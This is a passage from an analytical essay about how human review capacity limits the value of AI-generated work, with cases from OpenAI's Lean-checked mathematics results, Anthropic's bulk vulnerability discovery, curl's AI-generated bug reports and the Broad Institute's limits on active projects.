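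Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, each with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that checking the translation means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. If a page takes an hour to check and a statement with its definitions takes three hours, Lean reduces the work from 249 hours to 36.

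In the October release, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If the results with and without one are otherwise alike, and Lean reduces review time by the same factor of about seven, reviewing all the main results takes 0.58 + 0.42 / 6.9 = 64% of the time it would take without Lean. Even if the formalised results took no time to review, the reviewers would still have 58% of the work. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, which would help more than making the existing ones easier to check.

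A machine can write such proofs quickly. In September, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that the model took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 went to formalising and verifying it.

Mathematicians then found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the two. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians are reading a different proof from the one the computer checked. The Lean check gives researchers no assurance that a method borrowed from the paper works.

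OpenAI also changed how it prepared each result between August and October. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that OpenAI staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that they took responsibility for their correctness. In October the company called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Output had grown from ten results to 372 families in about two months, while the share of main results with a Lean proof had fallen from 100% to 42%. In the queueing models, review similarly becomes shallower when volume outgrows capacity. However, OpenAI may also have thought that the October results needed less preparation because many of them were less important.

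### Holding a proof back

OpenAI treated a later result more cautiously. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

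If the five physicists divide the pages equally and need an hour per page, the work will take each of them almost six weeks full-time. Until they finish, nobody else can build on the proof and spread an error in it to other papers, but nobody else can look for errors either. After the October release, by contrast, a fatal sign error that OpenAI had missed before publishing came to light within a day.

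Meta's AI system Muse Spark has produced results at a pace closer to what people can absorb. ETV Bharat reports that it helped mathematicians co-author six papers, which solved five open problems. When mathematicians write the papers with it, their available time limits the number of papers, and therefore the amount of unfinished work, without anyone setting a cap. This also means fewer problems are solved, at least until mathematicians can work faster.

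OpenAI has promised workshops and conferences on the major results, along with better citations and clearer explanations in future releases. Corrections appear as new versions of a manuscript, and the old versions stay public. Workshops add reviewing hours, and clearer papers take less time to check, but none of these measures slows the arrival of new manuscripts. Reviewers are also volunteers who can refuse, and one association of mathematicians has asked its colleagues to stop collaborating with OpenAI, according to Infobae.

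### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Even if every manuscript came with a Lean proof, mathematicians would still have to work out why the results are true. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, that understanding is the main aim of academic mathematics and that answers are only part of it. As Nie and colleagues summarise the argument, people who publish AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a lot of work to the research community.

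Cohn finds AI models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs are often cryptic, with elaborate calculations and needless complications, and reading one carefully can be very unpleasant even if it contains important new ideas. Human proofs often start out like this too, but mathematicians usually tidy them up before publishing. Mathematicians get less credit for polishing someone else's discovery than for making one, so few have a reason to tidy up AI proofs. Cohn expects the way credit is given to change, perhaps quickly.

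Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory, is an example from before AI. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Even so, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had much less impact than a proof of such a problem normally would. A count of sound results would give it the same weight as a proof that opened up a new field.

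People constantly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and a Lean proof may make this safer. Cohn responds that people who lack understanding often don't know which question to ask. Whether they need to understand the proof probably depends on the result. OpenAI also announced in October that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the proof is correct, computer scientists who had relied on the hypothesis can use the result without reading the proof. But they will probably have to understand how the proof works to find out whether practical algorithms can become faster.

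The University of Oxford's *Mathematics and AI* compares some AI output to walking directions so detailed that they mention even a pebble to avoid. A walker who follows them exactly will arrive but will have learned nothing about the way. Tao suggests building libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs for people to refine (The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). In the terms used for limits on unfinished work, the rough proofs would be options, and mathematicians would commit only to those they chose to refine.

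In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao also says that the amount of automation people can usefully adopt is roughly proportional to how strictly they verify the results. A group that checks every proof in Lean could therefore let AI generate far more than a group that relies on reading. Strict verification alone may not be enough if the group also wants to understand what it has proved. In a lecture at Caltech three days after the October release, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to wider ends, and that pursuing it alone now harms mathematics.

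### Ten thousand security holes

In software security, people have to fix the flaws AI finds as well as check them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand security holes of high or critical severity in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck has already moved from finding such holes to patching them.

After a report arrives, the software's maintainers have to confirm the vulnerability and write, test and release a fix. Users then have to install it. Anthropic does not quantify maintainers' capacity in its account of the bottleneck, but an example shows how quickly a backlog could form. If the model finds 2,000 vulnerabilities a week for five weeks and maintainers can fix 500 a week, 7,500 are left at the end, enough for another 15 weeks of work.

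Pausing the search until reviewers catch up would help much less here than in a research group with a similar backlog, because the vulnerabilities were in the software before the model found them and stay there if nobody looks. Maintainers gain more from fixing the most dangerous ones first. All ten thousand are of high or critical severity, so maintainers need a finer ranking, perhaps by how many people use the software.

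AI can also write the fixes, but someone has to review them. A falling error count showed that Claude's fixes to Anthropic's programming interface worked, but a security hole may cause no visible errors until someone exploits it, so maintainers have to rely more on tests and on reading the code. Anthropic's figure for Project Glasswing counts what the model found. The number of holes that maintainers have confirmed and repaired would better measure how much safer the software has become.

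### False reports at curl

Maintainers have a different problem if most of the reports are wrong. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and from 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security holes in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in his blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project was receiving about two reports a week. He judged about a fifth of them to be AI slop, and only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability.

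The curl security team had seven members and received two reports a week. Each report occupied three or four of them for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of combined time. One report in 20 identified a real vulnerability, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each one it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and a single false report could use up all of that time.

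The reward gave people a reason to send in reports they had not checked. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of earning $1,000. Someone who needs two days to investigate and write it will probably not bother for an expected $50, but someone who can generate it with a chatbot in five minutes may well send it. As in Bergstrom and Gross's model of journals, making submission easier attracts weaker submissions.

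Stenberg ended curl's rewards for reporting security holes at the end of January 2026, though people can still report them unpaid. This protects the team's time, but it may also put off skilled people who did careful work for the reward. Any later change in the quality of reports will be hard to attribute to the decision, because AI models were improving over the same months and we can't observe what would have happened if curl had kept the rewards.

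The project has also benefited from AI. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team a long list of possible faults that he had found with AI tools, and the developers made about 50 fixes as a result. His list was probably more useful than the other AI-assisted reports because of the quality of his tools and his skill in using them. A ban on all AI-assisted reports would have deprived curl of those fixes.

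### Fewer active projects at the Broad Institute

curl's team could make reports less attractive but had no control over how many people sent. A laboratory can decide how many projects it starts. The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, tried this before AI could generate research results. Sheila Dodge, Don Kieffer and Nelson Repenning describe its experience in *Breaking Logjams in Knowledge Work* (2018). The institute limited the number of active projects and made its queues visible, and the authors report that work moved faster.

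Queues in knowledge work are easy to overlook because a half-finished analysis is only a file on someone's computer, whereas samples waiting for a machine visibly pile up. If all the projects are on display, a manager can see how many are waiting and what each is waiting for. People can then decide together which projects to pause, instead of each person neglecting a different one without saying so.

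The limit helps even if nobody works any faster. Suppose a team has ten projects that each need a month of its time. If it rotates among them, they all finish around the end of the tenth month. If it does them one after another, one finishes each month, and the average wait is 5.5 months. If switching between projects also wastes a fifth of the team's time, the rotating team needs 12.5 months, so the limit increases output as well as shortening the average wait.

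The Broad Institute's experience is a more direct test of limits on unfinished work than the factory studies are, because it involves research staff whose tasks vary and are hard to predict. But the institute's limit applied to projects carried out by people, whose working hours already restricted how many they could start. AI agents remove that restriction, so a group that uses them probably needs an explicit limit more than the institute did. The group would also have to limit how much work enters review, since pausing a few human projects does little if agents can fill the queue overnight.

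Dodge worked at the institute, and Kieffer and Repenning teach this way of organising work, so all three had reasons to want it to succeed. Laboratories that try a limit and abandon it seldom write articles about it. The institute also introduced the limit and the visible queues together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, or whether the extra attention from managers would have been enough on its own. A research organisation with several similar groups could find out by displaying the queues in all of them and adding the limit in half. It should time each project from the day someone requests it, to include any wait before work starts.
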